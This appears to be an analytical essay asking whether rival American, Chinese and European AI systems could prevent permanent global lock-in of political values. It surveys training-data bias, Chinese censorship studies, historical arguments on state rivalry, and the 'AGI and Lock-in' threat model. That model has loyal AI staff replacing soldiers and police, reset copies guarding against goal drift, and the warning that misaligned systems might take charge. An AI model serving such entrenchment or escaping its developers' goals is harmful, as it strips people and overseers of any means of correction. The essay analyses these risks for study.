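# Can Rival National AI Systems Prevent the Global Lock-In of One Set of Political Values?

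## What is the argument, and what would count as lock-in?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer political questions and do a growing share of the work people used to do. The most capable ones come from a handful of American and Chinese organisations, and many other governments are paying for their own models. Some people see this spread as protection against a distant but serious danger, that one set of political values might become permanent across the whole world. They argue that this can't happen if several powers build their own AI.

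Suppose one government or company supplied the AI that ran ministries, courts, schools and armies everywhere. Its values would reach every country at once, and people who objected would have no other system to turn to and no state outside its reach. The online essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives this danger as its first argument against a "unipolar" world, warning that central control could permanently embed values that large parts of humanity reject. In its strongest form, the argument for rival systems is that if the United States, China and Europe each ran on their own AI, a bad set of values in one would stay there as long as the others could refuse it. This would not require anyone to be wise or benevolent, or the powers to trust each other.

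States also make the argument, and they have an interest in the outcome. In February 2025, China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, contrasted American "exclusivity" with a multipolar order in which each country pursues its own vision of AI. Others are tempted by the opposite course. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists, among the reasons people give for fearing a world of many AI powers, that the United States could use its present lead to lock in Enlightenment values everywhere and that the chance may not last.

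A national AI system here means a model built mainly by organisations under one state's law and influence. The state need not own it. OpenAI's models are American in this sense and DeepSeek's are Chinese, though companies make both. Sovereign AI is a policy. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) defines it as a government's effort to put the development and control of models, infrastructure and data in domestic hands. Few governments fully achieve this. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15, and describes what most other countries have as "partial sovereignty". France, for example, backs the model developer Mistral, but Mistral is building its data centres in partnership with the American chipmaker Nvidia.

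Taiwan went further. Its $7.4 million TAIDE project took Llama models from the American company Meta and continued training them on Taiwanese government and media data. Chavez reports that one aim was to offer an alternative to Chinese chatbots, which Chinese law requires to adhere to "core socialist" values. Whether such a model has Taiwanese political values or only Taiwanese vocabulary depends on where a model's political values come from.

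### How a language model comes to have political leanings

Developers make a model in stages, and political leanings can enter at any of them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers show it examples of good answers and then reward the kinds of answers people prefer, often using a second model, called a reward model, to score them. Finally, they write a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before every conversation.

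The best evidence on the training text itself comes from *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025), which sampled the training data of three openly documented model families and used other language models to classify the documents. Only about 5 percent of the pretraining documents took a political side. Among those, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by a ratio of 1.7 to 2.6 to one. The ratio was above six to one in the example answers used to post-train one of the families. The researchers then gave the models 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites, 2,160 times each in varied wordings. They compared the models' positions on eight issues with the positions in their training text. The correlation averaged 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match, and it was already strong in most of the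 base models. A correlation across eight issues, all in English, cannot prove that the text caused the positions, but it is hard to think of a likelier source.

Developers try to choose a model's values during post-training. The large laboratories write documents, sometimes called constitutions, that set out the values they want a model to have, and *A Thousand AI Constitutions* describes how they use these documents to instil those values. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* calls the company's document the "final authority" on how its model Claude should behave.

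Post-training can also make a model favour one country over another. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared the base and post-trained versions of seven small models from American, French and Chinese laboratories. They described incidents between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft that had crossed a border, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Post-training moved six of the seven models towards their makers' side. The Western models shifted against China, and three of the four Chinese models shifted towards it. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, changed the most. Its base version had no measurable preference about China, while its post-trained version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. No other Chinese model clearly favoured China after post-training, and with only seven models, the shift in six of them could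 be due to chance.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why one found political positions in base models and the other found base models close to neutral. Ceron and colleagues asked about welfare, migration and the environment, while Bladon and Bent asked about blame between states and acknowledge that their test may have missed preferences in the base models. Pretraining can also influence post-training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that the models used to score answers during post-training carry value biases from their own pretraining, and that these biases persisted when the researchers varied the source and amount of preference data. Most likely, a model's broad outlook comes mainly from its pretraining text and its national biases mainly from later training, but the evidence about national biases rests heavily on Qwen.

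System prompts are the quickest and bluntest tool. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok, telling it to assume that some media information is biased (Fortune, 2025). The New York Times reran 41 political questions under xAI's successive prompts (The Decoder, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*). By 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues (quoted in FlowingData, *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences*, 2025), presumably against Musk's wishes. Prompting also gave Bladon and Bent only partial control when they told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible. Its preference for China shrank by 56 percent on one form of the question and 36 percent on the other.

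All such measurements need some caution. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) notes in its review of the field that early tests overstated how far models lean left, and that small changes in the format of a question can change the result. Still, a government that adapts someone else's base model can plainly change some of the model's politics, though probably not all.

### What would count as lock-in

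Developers revise the political leanings of today's models every few months, but the fear of lock-in is about values that last. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman defined lock-in in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Under their definition, global value lock-in happens at a particular time if powerful actors might still end up with many different values before it, but afterwards all hold values from a much smaller part of that range and are very unlikely ever to go outside it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows.

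The definition counts only powerful actors, so a world could be locked in while millions of people went on disagreeing with their rulers, provided that none of them ever gained power. It is also broader than the popular fear of one ideology taking over the planet, because two blocs with different and unalterable creeds would satisfy it if the range of possible values had once been much wider. "Very unlikely" refers to the judgement of an extremely well-informed observer who had watched millions of civilisations like ours run their course. The intended timescale is at least millions of years, though a freeze of a few centuries would still be bad for anyone born into it.

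The philosopher Toby Ord had defined lock-in as occurring when key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change", a definition that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject. A ruler might be able to repeal the state's founding doctrine at any time, but have convictions and advisers that make it all but certain he never will. The doctrine is not locked in under Ord's definition, because the ruler could change it, but it is under the newer one, which depends on whether change will happen. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman object that Ord's definition requires somebody to decide whose abilities matter, which is difficult in a society full of artificial minds made to dislike certain changes.

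The two also differ in purpose. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) was classifying catastrophes, and wrote of humanity being locked into "a bad set of futures". The survey *What is lock-in?* points out that his categories include a dystopia that its inhabitants want because they misjudge how much better life could be. The definition in *AGI and Lock-in* covers good outcomes as well as bad ones. It could include a permanent guarantee of basic human rights, or the settled view of a society that had reflected for centuries and remained open to argument. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that its definition does not distinguish the second case from a rash decision to make today's best guess permanent.

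This complicates the hope that rivalry will prevent lock-in. If every power freely rejected slavery and never changed its mind, the range of values would be permanently narrower, but hardly anyone would want a rival state to keep slavery for the sake of variety.

### How AGI could make values permanent

Past regimes lost hold of their values when founders died, soldiers and officials changed sides, new technologies favoured new customs, or foreign armies invaded. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove each of these causes. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They do not assume AI far beyond human ability.

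The first requirement is exact storage. A written constitution records only a little of what its drafters thought, and later generations argue about the rest. An institution with AGI could store a whole artificial mind that had spent a long time learning what the founders meant, including in hard cases. Keeping several digital copies would also protect against corruption. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1 percent chance of corruption, and the errors are independent, then a majority vote among three copies goes wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and a vote among five about once in 100,000. The error rate falls exponentially with the number of copies. One fire or earthquake could destroy several copies, so the institution would keep them in many places.

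Storing the values achieves nothing unless somebody acts on them, so the institution also needs loyal staff. Every dictator has depended on people who might refuse an order. AGI systems could fill the posts the institution needs to survive, including those in the army, the police and the power stations, so that a human strike or mutiny would no longer threaten it. This assumes that developers can give an AI system the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. The authors think the version of the problem that matters here is comparatively easy, partly because a regime without competitors can use slow, expensive and heavily tested systems. A regime with competitors may not be able to. If the attempt to give AI systems the intended goals failed, the authors expect that systems with the wrong goals would probably end up in charge, which would not preserve political variety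 either.

Even loyal systems might drift as they learned about a changing world. To guard against this, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind whenever a hard question arose, tell it only what it needed to know, and ask for a ruling. It could also brief several copies differently and let them compare conclusions. MacAskill likens this to a Supreme Court that could ask the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they had meant. A very cautious institution could even forbid any line of philosophy that made its systems waver.

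To deal with threats from outsiders, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, or a large majority of the world's powers acting together. It would need to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, forming an institution of comparable strength, or escaping into space. Watching everyone would be affordable. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing hardware that was, by one estimate, roughly comparable to a human brain, and the authors expect AI systems to eventually far outnumber people.

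Rival national AI systems are supposed to help at this last point by ensuring that no such dominant institution exists. They do much less about the earlier points, because a single country could store its values, staff its government with loyal AI and check for drift without ruling anyone else. MacAskill likewise says that lock-in within one country could last indefinitely if that country later came to dominate the world or merely kept its share of power.

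*AGI and Lock-in* argues for the "feasibility as opposed to likelihood" of lock-in. It presents the points about storage and about stopping challengers as solid, and the claim that goals can be kept stable as less certain. It says little about whether anyone would choose to build such an institution, beyond observing that some past authoritarian leaders seem to have wanted lasting influence, and that getting different actors to agree looks like a bigger obstacle than the cost. MacAskill goes further and thinks it reasonably likely that a single dominant power will arise in the decades after AGI. That is one philosopher's judgement about an event with no precedent, and a reader can accept the mechanism for lock-in without sharing it.

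### Pluralism between states and within them

Political value pluralism, as a fact about the world, means that people or institutions with real influence hold competing views about how societies should be governed. It has two forms that are easy to confuse. Pluralism between states exists when different states stand for different political values, whatever each allows at home. Pluralism within a state exists when its people can hold, voice and act on different values.

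Suppose the world consists of three empires, one enforcing a religious law, another a party doctrine and the third the cult of a founding family. Each has its own AI, trained on its own official texts, and uses it to find and silence dissenters. This world has pluralism between states but none within them. If none of the empires ever changed its values, the world would also meet the definition of global value lock-in. Conversely, a single world federation would have no rival states but could still have pluralism within it, with free elections and parties that disagree about nearly everything.

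Rival national AI systems directly affect only pluralism between states. China Daily describes this kind of pluralism when it pictures each nation pursuing its own vision, but it leaves open who within each nation chooses that vision. Anyone who argues that rivalry would also protect dissidents or minorities needs to explain why competition between states would loosen a government's control over its own people.

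Both forms differ from the pluralism of Isaiah Berlin, the twentieth-century philosopher who argued that genuine human values, such as liberty and equality, conflict, and that no single correct formula settles how much of one to give up for another. Berlin's claim is about the values themselves, so if it is true, it would hold even under a world government whose citizens all agreed, and even for one person choosing between a career and a family. It gives a reason to regret lock-in, since any fixed settlement would sacrifice something of real worth, but no reason to expect that competing states will prevent it.

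### What the argument needs

For rival national AI systems to prevent global value lock-in, five conditions have to hold together.

1. The systems must carry different political values. Three models with the same outlook under three flags would preserve nothing.

2. Several of them must survive in the market. A national model that hardly anyone uses, or that falls years behind, leaves its country dependent on somebody else's.

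3. No leader may be able to end the rivalry. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the danger is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the whole world.

4. The rivals must not freeze their values side by side, either separately, behind defences that nobody can breach, or jointly, through treaties that AI enforces. Someone who fears only a single worldwide ideology could drop this condition. Someone who fears lock-in as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it cannot.

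5. Competition must not itself select one set of values. If states can keep up only by governing in the same way, the rivalry could last for ever and the differences would still go.

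## Why would rivalry between states keep political values open?

The five conditions are worth testing only if rivalry between states keeps political values open when those conditions are met. Writers argued that rivalry has this effect long before computers existed. A regime with neighbours can lose a war to them, its people can see how others live, and those who dislike it enough may be able to leave. If these pressures are real, they explain how competition between states could weaken a government's control over its own people.

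### Kant's preference for many states

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), his plan for ending war, the German philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that separate states are better than one state that has absorbed the rest. He thought independent states are in a condition of war even when nobody is fighting, because no court stands above them and each judges its own case, but he still preferred this to a single world power. He argued that laws weaken as a government's territory grows, and that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" that uprooted whatever good had begun to grow and then collapsed into anarchy, so it would not bring lasting peace.

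Kant believed that every ruler would like to bring peace by ruling the world, but that differences of language and religion prevent this. These differences breed hatred and supply pretexts for war, but he expected people to come closer to agreeing on principles as culture grows. Unlike despotism, which makes peace by exhausting everyone, the resulting peace would rest on the strength of all the parties and come "through their balance, through their most vigorous competition".

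Anyone who values political variety for its own sake will find only partial support in Kant. He wanted every state to become a republic, meaning a representative government that separates making laws from carrying them out. He regarded the world's faiths as changeable vehicles for one true religion. He accepted that a world republic was right in theory, but proposed a league against war because states would refuse anything stronger. He expected values to converge, and he thought separate states would let this happen without a conqueror. If that agreement became permanent, it would be a form of lock-in, though one that few people would regret.

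Kant's claim that governments of large territories have weak laws was reasonable when an order could take months to reach a distant colony. It also offered reassurance that a world despotism would collapse on its own. A government with loyal AI officials in every province and cheap surveillance would not have that weakness. If Kant was right that a world government would become despotic but wrong that it would then collapse, the case for keeping states separate is stronger than he thought.

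### Caplan on how totalitarian regimes end

The economist Bryan Caplan drew a similar conclusion from twentieth-century history in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He had posted its main points on the site Econlib (2005). He began by noting that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's fell in war after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and its Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and moved towards a market economy. Caplan asked whether such regimes are short-lived by nature or the world was lucky, in which case future dictators could learn from the failures.

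Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes ended either because foreign armies destroyed them or because they softened when a new leader took over. Dictators have every reason to look for equally hard successors, so he explains the softening by the influence of the outside world. According to Forethought's summary of his argument in *AGI and Lock-in*, Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in non-totalitarian societies were obviously "richer and happier".

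A totalitarian regime could try to keep its future leaders ignorant of its freer rivals, but officials who know nothing of foreign science and industry cannot build weapons to match foreign ones. Caplan called this the totalitarian dilemma. A regime survives its founder only if the successors stay loyal, yet as long as it has freer rivals, it must expose those successors to the influences most likely to demoralise them.

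A world government would have no foreign army to fear, no richer neighbour to envy, and no rival to fall behind if it stayed ignorant. Caplan therefore saw movement towards world government as the main political danger, and anything that solves the problem of succession as the main technological one. In an excerpt on Econlib (2008), he gave a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more, though he admitted to a good deal of guesswork. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gave a much lower estimate, partly because it considered regimes that never end. A later version put the chance below 1 percent, using what it called a highly simplified calculation, and all of these estimates rest on little data.

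Caplan's argument does not show that having several states is enough to keep political values open. He told the Utilitarian Podcast that George Orwell's *1984* inspired much of his thinking, and Orwell's world has three superstates, all closed off and in no danger of losing, where tyranny can last forever. Caplan's mechanism requires at least one rival that is visibly better to live in and a regime that cannot ignore it. Three AI-run empires with different official ideologies might meet neither requirement.

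North Korea is a harder case because it is real. It borders one of the world's richest democracies, yet the Kim family has twice handed power from father to son without the regime softening much. Caplan said in the same interview that the regime had cut out almost all external pressure, and that its nuclear weapons might give it something close to immortality. But its isolation has kept it poor. The totalitarian dilemma is therefore a real choice, and a small state with a nuclear deterrent can choose isolation, though a state that hopes to lead the world in technology has much more to lose by doing so.

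In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, a later Econlib post on Orwell, Caplan also explained softening without reference to foreign rivals. He argued that revolutions bring bloodthirsty believers to the top, while stable regimes attract "slightly squeamish risk-averse opportunists", who far outnumber the believers after two generations. On this view, Mikhail Gorbachev began his reforms without realising how dangerous they were, and was then too squeamish to save the regime by mass murder. Both explanations could be true, since Soviet backwardness may have led Gorbachev to start the reforms and his temperament may have kept him from stopping them. But the more of the softening the second explanation accounts for, the less rivalry contributed, and a world state with human officials might soften too.

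Foreign rivals can also help a dictator. A reader quoted in the same post reminds Caplan of his own argument that war is an effective way to justify ruthless repression at home. A world government would have no foreign enemy to use as a justification. Rivalry between states therefore gives rulers a reason to reform but also an excuse to avoid it, and Caplan's few cases cannot show which effect is usually stronger.

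### Somewhere else to go

People can leave a bad state only if there is another one to go to, so nobody could leave a world government that became oppressive. An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, centres its case against world government on this point. A single voter has almost no chance of changing an election and so has little reason to study the issues, whereas someone choosing where to live decides the result and has good reason to find out what each place is like. States that want to attract workers, investment and trade must also offer something in return, which limits how badly they can govern.

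The essay concedes that a world government might let people move more freely between its regions than they now can between countries. Moving would let them escape a region's policies, but not those the centre imposed everywhere. Separate states do not guarantee an exit either, because one government has to let people out and another has to let them in. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, after more than two million of its citizens had left. Departures can also help a regime. The economist Albert Hirschman noted in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that rulers in Latin America had long encouraged their critics to go into exile, because they caused less trouble abroad.

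Exit does more to keep political values open when exiles can keep arguing from abroad, and Europe is the usual example. In his essay "Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences" (1742), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that nothing favours learning more than a group of neighbouring, independent states linked by trade and politics. He reasoned that borders limit the authority of ideas as well as the power of kings. Descartes's physics was popular in France but met resistance abroad, and Newton's theory had its severest critics outside England. In China, Hume thought, a single large empire with one language had let the authority of Confucius spread unopposed.

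Modern historians have turned Hume's remark into a theory of why the modern economy began in Europe. Eric Jones argued in *The European Miracle* (1981) that Europe's division into many states protected it against any one ruler blocking change across the whole continent. When Louis XIV ended toleration for French Protestants in 1685, well over a hundred thousand of them took their skills to neighbouring states. Walter Scheidel argued in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe's later breakthroughs depended on the failure of every attempt to rebuild an empire on the Roman scale, whereas Chinese dynasties repeatedly restored an empire of that size.

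Joel Mokyr's version of the argument, in *A Culture of Growth* (2016), bears most directly on dissent. Many European rulers wanted to silence heretics and troublesome philosophers, but they could not coordinate. Galileo, under house arrest in Italy, had his last great book printed in Leiden. Thomas Hobbes fled from England to Paris, wrote *Leviathan* there, and fled back to England when the book offended people in France. Neither country was tolerant by modern standards, but they objected to different things. Mokyr adds that division alone would have achieved little. A writer whom one prince had banished could keep an international audience because scholars across Europe read one another's work and exchanged letters in a network they called the Republic of Letters.

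Economic historians disagree about how much political division helped Europe's economy. S. R. Epstein argued in *Freedom and Growth* (2000) that fragmented authority held it back before the industrial age. Lords, towns and guilds each defended their own tolls and privileges, which made trade expensive, and markets grew where rulers managed to override them. Much of this fragmentation was within states, so his argument does not directly contradict a theory about competition between states, but it does make it difficult to credit political division in general with Europe's growth. India also had many competing states for long periods and did not industrialise first. With so few regions to compare, historians cannot easily separate the effect of having many states from the effects of Europe's other differences.

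The claim about dissent is better supported than the claim about growth, because the evidence for it is people and books that can be traced across particular borders. It is also the claim that matters for lock-in. But it depends on people and ideas being able to cross borders, and a government with advanced AI might be able to close them.

### Which mechanisms would survive AI?

Foreign defeat would remain possible as long as the rivals were similarly strong and an attack had some chance of success. Nuclear weapons have made defeat much less likely for the states that own them, and AI might strengthen defence further. Foreign pressure can also change a country without a war. Forethought gives the example of Japan, which had almost completely given up guns during its long isolation and took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. But Japan changed by becoming more like the foreigners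 it feared, so such pressure can change one country's customs while making the world less varied.

Softening at succession is more fragile, because medicine may keep dictators alive. Caplan has estimated an 80 percent chance that an ageless Stalin would still be ruling Russia. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, disagrees. He fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, a statistical method, to databases of political leaders to estimate how age changes their risk of losing power. When he removed the effect of ageing, the average dictator's time in power rose by only four years, from about twelve to about sixteen. *AGI and Lock-in* cites this calculation, which Sandberg described in an interview that Wiblin and Harris (2018) published as *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*.

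Few dictators die peacefully at home. A new dictator has many enemies and a high risk of losing power. The risk drops as he eliminates them, then later rises slowly again, partly because he is growing old. Throughout his rule, the main threat comes from the powerful people around him, who may tire of waiting to replace him.

A short average stay in power is little reassurance if a single lasting regime can do the damage. Suppose an ageless ruler lost power at a constant rate, with an average stay of sixteen years. His chance of lasting a century would be e^(−100/16), or about 1 in 500. The real chance would probably be higher, because the risk of losing power falls once a ruler has removed his competitors, and higher still for someone who removed them as thoroughly as Stalin did. Jacob Nyrup of the University of Oslo reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since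 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Longer lives and better methods of holding on to power may both have contributed.

Sandberg's result also depends on dictators relying on human insiders. If ambitious generals and ministers usually end dictatorships, replacing them with obedient AI systems would prolong a dictator's rule far more than any medicine. It would also remove Caplan's squeamish opportunists, since nobody would need to rise through the ranks. So although the estimate is reassuring about life extension, it gives strong reason to worry about loyal AI, which could carry out a dead founder's wishes without a successor.

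AI might free a regime from the totalitarian dilemma as well. A young Soviet official who studied Western industry would also see Western shops, which could weaken his loyalty. An AI system might study a rival's technology in full without becoming less loyal, so the regime could keep up with the outside world without being changed by it. This would work best if engineers could separate a system's goals from the rest of its thinking, which Forethought considers possible but uncertain. Otherwise the regime would have to reset the systems that knew most about its rivals to keep their goals from drifting, and would lose some of what they had learned.

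The example of other countries influences the public as well as officials, but governments can already block foreign news, watch who looks for it and punish those who pass it on. 80,000 Hours adds that better lie detection could help a regime keep anyone with doubts out of important jobs, though it also notes that new technology can make it easier for people to share information and support resistance. A government whose soldiers and police are machines does not have to block everything, because it can survive a good deal of public envy of life abroad.

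Emigration would be a much weaker check on governments with AGI. Governments now have an economic reason to keep workers content, and other countries have one to admit them. Once machines did the work, a regime would lose little when its people left, and a host country would gain little by taking them in. The regime might therefore let its critics leave more readily, but their departure would no longer press it to govern better. Emigration would still save those who managed to leave, if another country accepted them on humanitarian or political grounds.

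AI also adds a channel that earlier dissidents did not have. A language model built abroad can explain a banned argument to millions of people at once in their own languages, answer their objections and put the official view in a wider context. Readers can ask it questions, which they could not do with the books of the Leiden press that printed Galileo. A censored model can still be useful if it censors different things from the reader's own government, as Paris did for Hobbes. Any country's models can influence people abroad, which is why Taiwan wanted an alternative to Chinese chatbots.

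A government can more easily cut off access to a foreign AI model when it runs on a foreign company's servers, because the government can block the connection. Open-weight models, whose developers have published the trained parameters, are harder to block because people can copy the files and run them on their own machines. They still need suitable hardware and some confidence that nobody is monitoring it. Even with access, people would encounter few different political views if American, Chinese and European systems gave much the same answers to political questions.

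## Do American, Chinese and European systems hold different political values today?

American, Chinese and European models give much the same answers to most of the political questions researchers have asked them. The clear exception is China's own politics, where most Chinese models refuse to answer, evade the question or repeat the government's line. The first of the five conditions is that the systems carry different values. Whether this exception meets that condition depends on how far the differences extend beyond a few forbidden topics and how hard they are to remove.

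### Questions about China

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five American ones, repeating most of them 100 times. The questions covered events that censors had suppressed on Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and subjects whose Wikipedia pages the government had blocked. Seven of the models dated from 2023, while DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-4o represented 2025. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent.

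Some of the answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for OpenAI's models, but two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, did no worse than OpenAI's on this measure.

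Pan and Xu think the difference between Chinese and American models is most likely due to companies complying with government rules, but they do not claim to have proved it. Chinese models might also know less because they learn partly from a Chinese internet that has been censored for decades. Missing text cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the Chinese models also did worse than the American ones in English, and the difference between Chinese and American models was much larger than the difference between languages. Weak engineering cannot be the main cause either, because the Chinese models refused far less often on 30 less sensitive questions.

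Newer models show the same pattern, with one exception. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, July 2026) asked models to write social media posts making various claims. Fifty of the claims were uncontroversial, and fifty were factual but critical of China, such as the claim that the Chinese military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the uncontroversial posts 96 percent of the time and the critical ones 18 percent of the time. The gap between the two rates was 55 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 64 for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. But it was only 7 points for GLM 5.2, from Z.ai, whose ChatGLM had also refused least in Pan and Xu's test. That is smaller than the gap of 14 to 18 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, so a company's own choices evidently matter as well as its nationality.

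The language of the question also affects a model's answers. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. In Chinese, the model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of a list of Communist Party talking points, compared with 7 percent in English and less in Spanish and Arabic. An evaluation by NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Party narratives as American models. American agencies have an interest in making Chinese products look bad, but their results agree with those of the academic studies.

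Refusals may also be giving way to answers that present the state's view, which are harder to notice. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports 21,708 trials on nine models that interpret images as well as text. From one generation of Chinese models to the next, open refusals fell while answers framed in the state's terms rose. This matters to anyone who hopes for competing values, because a model that defends the government's actions at Tiananmen Square offers a rival idea of how to govern a society, whatever its merits, while one that refuses to discuss the subject only withholds facts. A study that counts only refusals would miss the answers that offer such an idea.

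### What the state rules require

China regulates AI's political values more directly than any other major AI power. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Pan and Xu describe how the state enforces these rules. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms with the internet regulator before release, and 238 services completed the filing in 2024. Officials check how models answer politically sensitive questions. In a campaign between April and July 2025, the regulator reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved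 their blocking of sensitive content.

The timing fits the idea that the rules cause the refusals. Pan and Xu tested a version of ChatGLM from before August 2023, and it refused much less often than Chinese models released later. But this is only one model, and its academic origins might also explain its openness. Its successor is still unusually open three years later.

The United States has used government purchasing to try to influence the political values of AI models. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma to be kept out. The order does not restrict what a company sells to anyone else, but a developer that wants government contracts may find it easier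 to change its model for all customers than to maintain two versions. None of the comparisons described here measured whether the order has changed any model's answers.

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, mostly regulates AI according to risk. It bans some uses, including social scoring and certain kinds of harmful manipulation. Developers of the most powerful general models must also assess and reduce serious risks, including those to fundamental rights. These rules express political values, but they do not specify what a chatbot should say about them. The Act also applies to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, so any influence it has on chatbots' answers would not be limited to European models.

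### In the model or around it

Some Chinese censorship happens outside the model. When Quelle and colleagues sent their 200 China-critical prompts to Kimi K3, a filter on Moonshot's service blocked 55 of them before the model could reply. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, with a group of mostly Western models on 100 questions about politically sensitive subjects in China. DeepSeek's answers differed clearly from those of the other models, but answers from a copy of the same model on Amazon's servers did not. This suggests that the company hosting a model can do much to add or remove a political slant.

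Other differences are in the trained model itself. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) looked for them inside two small models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B (2024) and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B (2025). Each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers as the model processes text. A crosscoder is a separate network that breaks these lists down into "features", patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea, and matches the features of one model with those of another. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved some features for each model alone so that the crosscoder would not miss ideas that the two models represented differently. They then strengthened or weakened individual features while the models generated text.

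Researchers found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced propaganda when they strengthened the feature and gave a more truthful answer when they weakened it. Qwen also had narrower features for the Party's positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. The researchers found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama, and strengthening it turned a balanced answer into a declaration of American superiority. Using either feature on the other model had almost no effect.

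The Qwen and Llama results are only partly symmetrical. The Party feature turned up in all five of the researchers' training runs and the American one in four. More importantly, Qwen refused to answer by default, whereas Llama gave a balanced answer that became nationalistic only when the researchers intervened. The researchers also found a Party feature in a DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek built that model on Qwen3-8B, so it is not independent evidence. They make no claim about where the features came from. Llama may well have absorbed American exceptionalism from ordinary American writing without anyone at Meta intending it.

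A Chinese model can carry the state's views in its parameters as well as in the filters around it, but other people can remove much of this influence. In *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) reports that a San Francisco company trained a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash and found that the censorship did not carry over. Foreign users of a Chinese open-weight model may therefore get little of Beijing's politics, but most people in China use the official services, where the filters apply.

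### How models describe political figures

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) makes the strongest case that national differences go beyond censorship. Models often answer direct questions about their opinions inconsistently, so the researchers measured those opinions indirectly. They asked 19 models available in 2024 to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as the American leaker Edward Snowden, in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. Then, in a fresh conversation, they showed the same model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They also tagged each person with the causes he or she had supported or opposed, which let them work out which politics each model tended to favour.

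The models differed most along a scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 55 percent of the variation. Western models were especially favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minorities. Models from the Arab world differed most from the rest. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese. The Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

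That last comparison changes both the language and the country, and Buyl and colleagues found that language alone shifted the results in a similar direction. An American model answering in Chinese would probably have moved part of the way towards the Chinese position. Another weakness is that each model rated its own descriptions, since two models might write similar texts and judge them differently. But the comparison is broad, and it did not depend on questions chosen to expose Chinese censorship.

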